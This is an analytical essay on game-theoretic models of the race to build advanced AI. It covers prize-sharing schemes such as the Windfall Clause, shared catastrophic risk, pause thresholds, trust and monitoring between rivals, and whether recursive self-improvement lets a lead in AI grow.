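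Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe behaviour could make the race longer, as could a loss of public trust in AI. Some safety work also makes a system more useful, because people want an AI that does what they ask. A team has a reason to do that work however hard it is racing.

Spending more would not necessarily protect the rest of the safety work. Two states could both spend heavily and remain nearly level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a small lead and a hostile rival can stay ahead only by giving up its precautions, however much both sides have spent.

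## Models in which the prize is shared

A contestant would have little reason to take risks to win if coming second were nearly as good as coming first. Second place can become more valuable in three ways: the winner can give away part of the prize, the contestants can own it jointly before anyone knows who will win, or the technology can spread so that the others can copy it. Redistribution relies on a promise that may be easy to break after winning. Joint ownership settles the shares beforehand, and copies that have already spread are hard to take back.

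### A winner that gives part of the prize away

The best-known scheme for redistribution is the Windfall Clause, under which an AI firm commits in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits. According to the EA Forum's *Windfall clause* entry, Bostrom first proposed the idea. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it in *The Windfall Clause*. Their illustrative scale works like income tax brackets, based on the firm's profits as a share of world output. A firm would give nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. A firm with profits equal to 2 per cent of world output would give away about a tenth of them. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20 per cent bracket.

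O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause mainly to spread the gains from AI and support people who lost their jobs. Bova and colleagues examined whether it could also make a race safer. They added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams sacrifice safety for speed. The model's enmity parameter, e, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.

The winner gives away a share t of the prize. Another number, w, measures how much the contestants dislike the uses of the donation. It is 0 if they value the donated money as highly as money they keep, and 1 if they think it no better than a disaster. Since the loser also values the donation, losing is not as bad as before, and the teams behave as if enmity had fallen from e to

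e × (1 − t)/(1 − t × w).

Suppose that e is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability. Without a clause, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to be sure of staying ahead. Then suppose the winner gives away half the prize (t = 0.5) for purposes both teams mostly like (w = 0.2). Winning is now worth 0.9, because the winner keeps 0.5 and values the donation at 0.4. The loser also values the donation at 0.4. Effective enmity falls to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.36.

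Both teams benefit. After allowing for the chance of disaster, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.32 and the second team's from 0 to 0.14. But a safety level of 0.36 still means a 64 per cent chance of disaster. Full safety would be possible only if the winner gave away five-sixths of the prize. The leader's expected payoff would then be 0.83, far more than it gets by racing for a prize it can keep. Bova and colleagues show that, where a clause can benefit everyone, the leader prefers the smallest donation that allows full safety.

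Under O'Keefe and colleagues' scale, firms would give away much less. Even a firm with profits equal to all of world output would donate only about 47 per cent of them. If profits were 2 per cent of world output, the donation would raise safety in the example from 0.2 to about 0.22. A clause designed to make a race safe would therefore have to require much larger donations than their illustrative one.

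### When it pays to join

Bova and colleagues distinguish between an early clause, which the contestants sign before they know their capabilities, and a late one, which they sign when everyone knows who is ahead.

Under an early clause that gives away the whole prize, nobody gains by cutting corners and every team gets 1 − w. Joining is rational if that is at least as much as a team expects from the race. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, this means joining if w is below about 0.4. In the more dangerous race with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, each team expects only about 0.17, so it should join if w is below about 0.83, even if it thinks the money would be put to a use only slightly better than disaster.

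When capabilities are public, the result depends on s, the leader's safety level without a clause. Some clause benefits everyone as long as w is no more than 1/(1 + s). Such a clause always exists when w is 0.5 or less, unless the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions anyway and would only lose by signing.

In this model, the more dangerous the race is, the more the contestants will give up to escape it, provided they recognise the danger. A leader that wrongly thought its AI was safe would see no reason to share.

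Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that no firm can benefit without joining. No signatory would then be at a disadvantage against a firm outside the scheme, but any competitor could block the clause by refusing to sign.

They also argue that an early clause is credible, because firms would rarely want to abandon it after learning who was ahead. This result applies to the period before anyone wins, and the model assumes that the winner then pays. If the teams thought the winner had only an even chance of paying, a promise to give away half the prize would have the same effect as a reliable promise to give away a quarter. The leader in the example would then choose a safety level of about 0.25 instead of 0.36.

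### Three laboratories and a smaller prize

A laboratory may go too fast because it is competing for the prize, and also because it does not count the losses a catastrophe would cause its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two causes.

In the model, three laboratories go through a takeoff that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. Slower progress usually leaves more time for safety research to make later systems less dangerous. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

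If the laboratories avoid catastrophe, each keeps a business worth, say, 1, and one also wins a prize worth 3. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize, to 55 per cent if it is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other.

When the three laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a common rule fixed that share at the level best for the three together, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 per cent.

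Gan explains the difference by calculating how much safer an extra month must make the takeoff before a laboratory will accept the delay. A racing laboratory requires a fall of about 0.083 in the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over the takeoff. The contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of that, the losses the laboratory ignores for 0.005, and ordinary impatience for 0.0025. Under the common rule, only impatience remains, so a fall of 0.0025 is enough.

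If the prize went to a laboratory at random, regardless of speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, removing 91 per cent of the difference between racing and the common rule. But if Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33 per cent with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the difference. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the danger it creates acts as if the rewards for speed were three times as large.

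Gan repeats the calculation for a less dangerous takeoff, with these results:

| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the difference that disappears if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Share that disappears if the contest goes second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower level of risk, the losses that laboratories ignore explain more of the difference on average than the contest does.

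The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the reward for arriving early at the level that would make them do so. The model is therefore not evidence that laboratories really race that fast. It implies that if they did, and the danger were that great, impatience and indifference to their rivals' losses would not be enough to explain it. If the risk at full speed were below about 12 per cent, those two motives alone would make laboratories race faster than Gan assumes.

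Shrinking the prize tests the effect of sharing more directly. In Gan's main case, the prize makes up half of the total value the three laboratories could gain. If it made up a quarter, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent, and if it made up three-quarters, the chance would rise to 81 per cent. In this example, partial sharing would therefore reduce the risk substantially but leave it far higher than it would be under the common rule.

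Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If audits led every laboratory to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, because the laboratories would respond by racing faster, which would undo part of the safety gain. If a single laboratory slowed to the common rule's pace and the others did not have to, the chance would be 57 per cent.

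### When everyone can copy

Gan's result about open source is an extreme case of diffusion. If every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, all three always work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so speed no longer helps a laboratory win the prize. Each laboratory's research also moves everyone forward, and the laboratory has to weigh its own benefit from an earlier arrival against the whole danger. The laboratories voluntarily slow down to the same pace as under the common rule.

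In the model, the laboratories do so much dangerous research largely because each hopes to get ahead. Publication removes that hope, so they do less of it, even though shared findings help everyone make progress.

Real publication would fall short of this ideal. Gan points out that a delay gives the publishing laboratory a head start, that laboratories may keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what they publish. The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the risk that someone deliberately misuses a system that anyone can copy.

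If American and Chinese laboratories in a race between the two states published everything, each state could use the other's discoveries, and neither would gain much from making them first. The states might still be unequal, because the one with more chips could run more copies of the same AI. Each would also have to trust the other not to keep its best work secret.

### Income can be divided more easily than security

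Gan writes about firms, and so do Bova and colleagues, who leave other kinds of competitors to future research. Bova and colleagues also assume that contestants can divide the prize like money.

If the whole prize could be divided, two states could agree that the winner would give the loser half. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would remove the reason to race even at an enmity of 1, because each state would get half whoever came first. A leader 0.2 ahead would expect 0.5 from sharing and 0.2 from racing. A leader would refuse to share only if its lead was above 0.5, because it could then expect more than half by racing.

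States could in this way divide some of what they hope to gain from AI, including income, new medicines and access to AI services. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists avoiding a wider gap between leading and lagging nations as one aim of sharing AI profits. In a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest that cross-border payments could make international competition for AI's benefits less adversarial.

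Security is relative, because a state can gain a military advantage only if another falls behind. If two states get equally good military AI at the same time, each may be more powerful than before, but neither has an advantage over the other. They cannot split a decisive strategic advantage, so they can only agree to do without one.

Sharing income therefore ends the prisoner's dilemma only if income accounts for enough of the prize gap. In RAND's model, with illustrative payoffs of 100 for coming first and 20 for coming second, the gap is 80, and states face a prisoner's dilemma whenever it is above 50. If income accounts for 50 of the 80, equal incomes would reduce the gap to 30 and turn the game into an assurance game. If income accounts for only 20, the gap would still be 60 and each state would still be tempted to race.

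Political scientists have debated relative gains more broadly. Liberal institutionalists held that international institutions could help self-interested states cooperate even without a world government. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood why realists think cooperation is difficult. Realists argue that a state may refuse a deal that would benefit it because it fears that the other side would benefit more.

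In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that the fear of the other side gaining more hinders cooperation between two states and is a good reason to treat their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. But he argued that this fear matters much less if the states would not face a prisoner's dilemma when considering only their own gains, and less still if there are more than two competitors. Powell also modelled when relative gains matter more or less.

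Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated how much concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between states in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions. He considered Powell's model constructive but thought it omitted other important reasons for states to care about relative gains. Powell defended the value of trying different assumptions about what states want and what limits them. Snidal offered another proof that the effect weakens as the number of states grows, this time without the assumptions Grieco disputed.

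The race between the United States and China is close to the two-state case, in which even Snidal expects concern over relative gains to make cooperation harder. Sharing with many other countries might be easier, but it would do little to narrow the gap between the two main rivals. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies has this weakness, because it would offer AI's benefits to supporters while keeping China behind.

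Snidal's point about the underlying game suggests that concern about relative gains should do less harm if both governments think the shared danger is large enough to make the race an assurance game. That concern could still turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma if the game was close to the boundary, as in the earlier example in which each state counted half of its rival's prize as a loss. But few governments can care only about relative gains, since one that did would be indifferent to a disaster that hurt both sides equally.

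### Making a promise to share hard to break

A winner could also refuse to share. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about this even when the winner is a company subject to the law. A firm that owed large sums under the Windfall Clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and it might find loopholes, defeat legal challenges, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would be even harder to hold to a promise to share, because no court could force it to pay.

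A promise to share may also be more expensive for a state than for a firm. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1 per cent chance of making $5 trillion a year in profit from AI by 2060. If it succeeded, it would owe about $488 billion a year, but the expected cost today is only about $650 million because success is unlikely and far away. A government racing one rival might think it had an even chance of winning soon. That government would have more to lose by making the promise, and its rival would have more reason to doubt that it would pay.

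One remedy is to share ownership before the race is decided. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the organisations distributing the windfall could own part of the firm. They also discuss a fund that would buy shares in AI companies, pay dividends to a wide public and let people vote on how it used its shares. The fund would affect companies immediately, so they would get used to it before the sums became enormous, but the immediate cost might make them less willing to accept it.

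Two governments could hold shares in each other's leading AI companies, so that the loser of the race would already have a claim on the winner's income. But the winning government could cancel that claim, and dividends would not protect the loser from military inferiority. Voting shares would give the loser some control over the technology, but governments would probably be unwilling to give a rival a say in companies they considered vital to national security. The Windfall Clause avoids this problem because firms share their profits but keep control.

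During the race, states could instead exchange something more useful than shares, such as chips or finished AI models. The winner could not refuse to deliver what it had already handed over. Chips would also help the other state keep up, which would reduce the security gap as well as the income gap. For the same reason, the leading state would be more reluctant to give away chips than money.

In a joint project, the two states would build advanced AI together, so neither would get it first. This resembles Gan's shared frontier. It deals with relative gains better than a transfer of money does, because both states get the same system at the same time. One state might still benefit more if it had more computing power or could put the system to military use faster.

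A joint project would not need the winner to be generous, but each state would have to trust the other not to run a secret project using what it learned from the joint one. The state hosting the computers could also seize them when the system was nearly ready. The partners could reduce that risk by dividing the hardware between them and requiring both governments to approve each major step. These measures would help only as long as neither state could copy the work and finish alone.

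Under a third arrangement, guaranteed access, the winner would promise to let the loser use its AI. If the winner kept the system on its own computers and answered the loser's requests, the loser could get medical advice, scientific research and much of the economic benefit, while the winner blocked military uses. The loser would share in the income but not the security, and the winner could end the service at any time.

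A complete copy of the system would do more, because the loser could run it independently and use it for defence, and the winner could not easily take it back. But a government that feared its rival would be unlikely to hand over such a copy after winning, even if it had promised to. A more believable agreement would have each side hand over every new system as it was built, before either had a decisive advantage, which would make guaranteed access almost the same as a joint project.

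Governments that believe in a decisive strategic advantage are therefore likely to resist the most reliable forms of sharing, because sharing in these ways would mean giving up their own chance of dominance. Bova and colleagues' results suggest that governments would be most willing to accept such arrangements if they thought the race was very dangerous and did not know who would win. A known leader might still agree if its lead was too small for it to win safely. A leader that thought it could take full precautions and still finish first would need some other reason to share.

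## Whether the risk of catastrophe outweighs the prize

Fear of a catastrophe might keep two governments from racing for the prize even if they will not share it. In RAND's model, a large enough danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Several authors argue that superintelligence is dangerous enough to do this. The finance researcher David Tan argues that the level of danger would not matter, because a catastrophe that strikes both sides gives neither a reason to wait.

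### Why a decisive technology would be dangerous to race for

Katzke and Futerman direct their argument at people who want the United States to race. They accept two of those people's premises without defending them:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.
2. States understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

They then argue that if both premises are true, a race is likely to end in war, loss of control over the AI or a dangerous concentration of power. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

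The argument about war is that if American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to stop the project before it was finished. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, if it thought it could keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite games run by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

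They consider three situations in which the United States could escape this danger, and find none of them promising. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might keep its project secret, but it would have trouble hiding the construction, energy use and supply chains. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Chinese espionage wouldn't remove the danger either, because stealing the American system would erase the lead, and failing to steal it would give China more reason to attack.

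If the first premise is true, loss of control is also more dangerous. Losing control of a system that could overpower the world's armies would do the most harm. The rapid progress that a decisive advantage requires would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control, and a race would draw people and computing power away from that work.

Even if the AI did what it was told, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over its rivals, and could stage a coup far more easily. Katzke and Futerman present this as a threat to American democracy, especially if the government builds the system quickly and in secret. China's leaders might well fear whoever controlled the system too, even though they would not regard the loss of democracy as a harm.

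These arguments make it plausible that the danger grows with the prize, but do not show which is larger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent, and expected a rival to go no further than sabotage, could accept both premises and still think the prize was worth the risk.

### How much danger is enough

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would race. American leaders believe they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, they should build it, because the risk of losing control is the smaller of the two. Given that 10 per cent risk, they should hold back only if they are more than 90 per cent sure that China will not build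 it.

Katzke and Futerman's payoff table for their trust dilemma requires much less trust, only about 11 per cent, because they assume much more danger. If 10 stands for the best outcome and 0 for the worst, a state that races alone gets 2, which is equivalent to an 80 per cent chance of the worst outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the best. When both race, each gets 1, which is equivalent to a 90 per cent chance of the worst. A government that thinks the danger is lower might still be in an assurance game, but it would need much more confidence in its rival.

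The August 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar case without describing how the disaster would happen. If building superintelligence has a probability r of ruining everyone, building it alone is a bad bet when ruin is more than (1 − r)/r times as bad as winning is good. The essay gives this ratio as 9 for a 10 per cent risk and 99 for a 1 per cent risk.

The rule compares building superintelligence with nobody building it, but a government that expects its rival to build it anyway does not think the second outcome is an option.

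### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan makes that expectation the starting point of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he first released in 2025 and revised in May 2026. In his model, two states decide when to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The first state pays a cost of I to deploy. With probability p its AI is safe, and it gains a prize worth V. If the AI is not safe, both states lose D. When the second state gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

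- deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state does better by deploying whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that the AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each state 1,000, and deployment costs 9. If AGI is worth 50, a state that deploys first can expect −64, while one that waits and lets its rival deploy can expect −100, so it deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of AGI values in which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 10 to about 121. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, states would still deploy at any value above 10, but they would expect a loss at values up to about 232.

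Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the less willing it is to attack. In his model, a state that refrains from deploying AGI may be destroyed anyway by its rival's AI.

Sharing the prize removes the effect, because the second state then loses less by waiting. In the example, giving the second state 20 per cent of the prize raises the value at which states deploy from 10 to only about 17. A 40 per cent share raises it to 50. With a share of about 48 per cent, neither state deploys until AGI is worth 232, the point at which deployment starts to benefit the two states together. With an even split, neither state ever gains by deploying first.

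A token share would therefore do little, and the share has to be larger when the catastrophe would be worse. If much of the prize is military security, which states cannot divide the way they divide money, a 48 per cent share may not be achievable.

Tan also proposes that developers post collateral and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The collateral would have to be twice D to have its full effect. He concedes that no company or state could afford that, though a smaller sum would help. A great power would also have to agree to let someone else hold the money.

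### What happens if nobody deploys

Tan and the supporters of restraint compare different options. Katzke and Futerman ask whether a state would rather build superintelligence or live in a world where nobody does, while Tan asks whether it would rather deploy first or second. He justifies his comparison by saying that the race has already begun and that the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

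We can complete his example by assuming that each state gets 0 if neither deploys, and that each has an even chance of deploying first if both race.

| Value of AGI | Deploy alone | Neither deploys | Both race | Wait while the rival deploys | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −64 | 0 | −82 | −100 | Assurance game |
| 150 | 26 | 0 | −37 | −100 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 300 | 161 | 0 | 30.5 | −100 | Both gain by racing |

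When AGI is worth between 10 and 121, a state does best to wait if its rival waits and to race if its rival races. This version of the game is therefore an assurance game in exactly the range of Tan's suicide region. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when AGI is worth between 121 and 232.

So Tan and his opponents could agree on every payoff and still disagree about what will happen. Tan's conclusion follows if each government is certain that the other will deploy. This is the fear motive in RAND's model, and the shared danger also leaves that motive unchanged.

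If a rival might hold back, the size of the catastrophe matters again. With AGI worth 50, a state should hold back if it is more than 22 per cent sure that its rival will too. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, 10 per cent would be enough.

Even a state with a determined rival may gain by waiting if the rival is not ready. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer as research continues, but in his comparison the rival deploys at once, with the same chance of success. If the rival instead needs another year and its AI is then 95 per cent likely to be safe, the expected loss from waiting falls to 50, compared with 64 from deploying now.

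Tan accepts part of this point. He says that if inspection shows a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader has time to put safety first. He also warns that inspection could set off a sprint near the end, when a trailing state learns that the leader is almost ready.

The cancellation also requires both states' systems to be equally safe. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 per cent. Deploying first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 100, so it would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing. Tan calls this reduction the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. Conversely, a government that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to let the rival deploy first, but I expect few governments to think that.

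These differences lead to opposite predictions about a smaller AI disaster that frightened both governments. Tan expects it to have little effect unless governments respond by imposing liability or sharing the prize. The disaster could even speed up the race if each government concluded that its own systems were safer. In an assurance game, the same disaster would reduce the trust needed for restraint.

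### When a pause is in a state's interest

Edward Roussel and colleagues try to work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. Four parameters affect the choice:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
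- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the loser gets nothing even if the winner's AI is safe. At 0.7, it gets 30 per cent of the value of a safe win.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is how bad a catastrophe would be, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead or a sprint has less effect on who wins.

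Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. The surveys show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they do not establish 15 per cent as the right number.

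The model has four outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to, as in an assurance game. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races to overtake it. In "Safe Harmony", both pause without needing to trust each other.

The following table applies their formulas to two evenly matched states and to a frontrunner with an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. It uses the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they illustrate. Each number is how many times worse a catastrophe must be than a safe win is good.

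| | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level states, loser gets nothing | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| Level states, loser gets 30% | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Never | Above 5.9 |
| Clear frontrunner, loser gets nothing | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| Clear frontrunner, loser gets 30% | Below 0.6 | Never | 0.6 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

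A smaller winner's advantage lowers every threshold, so a less severe catastrophe is enough to make a pause stable. More uncertainty about the technology also makes a pause easier to sustain. If that uncertainty doubles, two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race can sustain a pause if they trust each other and the severity of the catastrophe is above 0.8. Above 2.2, they can sustain it without trust.

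When one state has a clear lead, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, so it may choose to race. But if the catastrophe is bad enough to deter the laggard, both states pause without having to trust each other.

Roussel and colleagues describe the pause as a moratorium, but in their formulas one state still wins superintelligence after both have paused, so their pause is closer to a very careful race. If a moratorium meant that nobody got superintelligence, and each government valued that outcome no more than a safe defeat, the first threshold for level states would rise from 1.6 to 5.7, the August essay's ratio for a 15 per cent risk. If each government valued the moratorium halfway between a safe defeat and a safe win, the threshold would stay at 1.6. So a government that thinks it is doing well without superintelligence should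 be much easier to persuade than one that thinks it is in decline.

Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The affiliation is relevant to the paper's claim that perceptions of the danger are rising, since some of the evidence comes from the institute's own open letter and polling. It does not affect the algebra, which anyone can check.

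The other evidence includes a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future, and the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. None of this shows how bad American or Chinese leaders think a loss of control would be compared with victory, and the model's outcome depends on that comparison.

### Danger that builds up as the race continues

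Tan's model and Roussel and colleagues' model each involve a single decision, whereas the two profit-maximising firms in Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model can keep adjusting their speed. The firms' behaviour falls into three regions, depending on how high the risk of disaster is while the leader is ahead of safety research.

To illustrate, suppose that a year of racing raises a firm's profits by about 20 per cent, a year of racing by its rival lowers them by about 10 per cent, and safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm. Suppose also that the risk is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety research. If the firms respond only to their current positions, the regions are:

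- Below about 5 per cent a year, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start level with safety research cannot keep to a safe pace for good.
- Between about 5 and 10 per cent, racing and a safe pace are both equilibria.
- Above about 10 per cent, a safe pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Firms that keep to the safe pace give up half their possible progress. If both do so, each loses about 5 points of profit growth a year, so they have no reason to avoid a risk smaller than that. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 10 points. If the risk is higher than that, the leader still gains by slowing down for a while.

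In the middle region, a leader cannot bring about a safe pace alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never slows down gets about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced.

A disaster ends both firms' profits, so they share the danger, as states do in Tan's model. But the leading firm can reduce the risk by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up, so the danger still affects its decision. In Tan's model, a state that waits only changes who deploys. His model seems closer to the truth if the danger from AI comes mostly from a single deployment. If the danger builds up while AI systems advance faster than safety research, a leading state would have more reason to slow down alone.

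Faster safety research also makes restraint easier. If safety research moved at 80 per cent of a racing firm's speed, the boundaries in the example would fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2 and 4 per cent, because the firms would give up less by slowing to its pace.

### Knowing that the other side is afraid

Even when both sides want to stop, they may fail to do so. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked if he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He said, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant it, their companies are in an assurance game, but their governments may not be.

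In this model, each of two firms advances at a steady speed until it stops for good. Only further progress creates danger, so once both have stopped, they keep their profits without additional risk. If the danger eventually outweighs the gains from progress, and each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both always stop. At a certain level of technology, each would rather stop if its rival does too, and a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and follow.

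Competition can still lead firms to develop AI further than one firm would alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival had made no progress would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two competing firms might continue to about 3.5.

A firm has less reason to stop first if its rival will learn of it late, because it falls behind while the rival continues, and the danger continues as well. With a long enough average delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Tan's states also race into a catastrophe that both would rather avoid, but these firms do so because neither can count on the other to respond quickly if it stops.

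Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival is a type that never stops. They consider a case where the danger is so great from the beginning that each firm would stop at once if its rival did too. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. If trust is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

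Better monitoring can make things worse when trust is moderate. A firm that expects to find out quickly whether its rival has stopped may wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring removes this problem.

Fudenberg and Koh say both models might also apply to competition between states. If they do, a government's own fear of catastrophe will not be enough to make it stop racing. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two governments might trust each other once each has shown it is rational, but two rational governments can disagree about the danger.

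In the example with AGI worth 50, a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe prefers to wait if its rival waits. A government that sees only a 1 per cent chance expects to gain 30.5 by deploying alone, so it races whatever its rival does. If the first government knows this, it races too, and would still race if it thought catastrophe more likely.

Suppose instead that both governments see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe but neither knows what the other thinks. Each should wait only if it is more than 22 per cent sure that the other will wait. Each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so one may race because it suspects that its rival expects it to. For restraint to be stable without an outside enforcer, both governments have to think the danger is large enough. Each also has to know that the other thinks so, and that the other knows it agrees.

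Inspection can supply some of this knowledge. Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which a rival could see and distinguish from most civilian AI. Detection would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Inspectors can see what a government is building, but they can only infer how dangerous it thinks the technology is. A government could give its rival better evidence of this by stopping a project in which it was ahead, because a government that thought the danger was small would have too much to lose by stopping.

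## Whether a lead in AI grows or is lost

The first premise of the winner-take-all belief is that the leader stays ahead long enough to matter. People who expect a lead in AI to grow argue that AI can do AI research, so the state with the best systems may also improve them fastest. A lead of a few months could then grow to several years.

### How six months could become five years

Suppose state A is six months ahead of state B and both progress at the same speed. When B reaches any given level of capability, A has already made six months of progress beyond it.

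Now suppose there is a threshold at which AI takes over most AI research and makes it ten times as fast. If A crosses it six months before B, A uses those months to make progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. B is then effectively five years behind when it crosses.

B then speeds up too, and six months later it reaches the point where A is now. The lead is still six months of calendar time, as in Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff. But A's AI is ahead of B's by five years' worth of progress instead of half a year's, and the gap stays the same as long as both keep up the new speed.

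AI may not speed up every part of research, though. Laboratories have to test ideas in experiments, which run on a limited number of chips. If a tenth of research time goes on experiments that AI cannot shorten, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only about five times as fast. The table shows how much progress A makes before B crosses the threshold, measured in months of research at the old pace.

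| Share of research time that AI cannot shorten | Everything else 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 60 | 600 |
| 10% | 11 | 32 | 55 |
| 25% | 10 | 18 | 23 |
| 50% | 8 | 11 | 12 |

If AI cannot shorten half of the research time, A gains at most twelve months of progress, however fast its AI works. Experiments need a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. But this estimate measures computing power, not time, so we cannot use it to tell which row of the table is right. A could also buy more chips with the money its AI earns, though this would take longer than improving its algorithms.

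The speed-up might not last either. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Progress slows again when the other parts limit it, or when the improved part has little room left for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

Suppose A leads B by six months and crosses a threshold that makes its research ten times as fast for two months, after which its pace returns to normal. B is then 24 months of normal-pace work behind, and stays that far behind until it crosses the threshold too. Two months later, B has had the same speedup and the gap is back to six months, so A's large advantage has lasted only about half a year.

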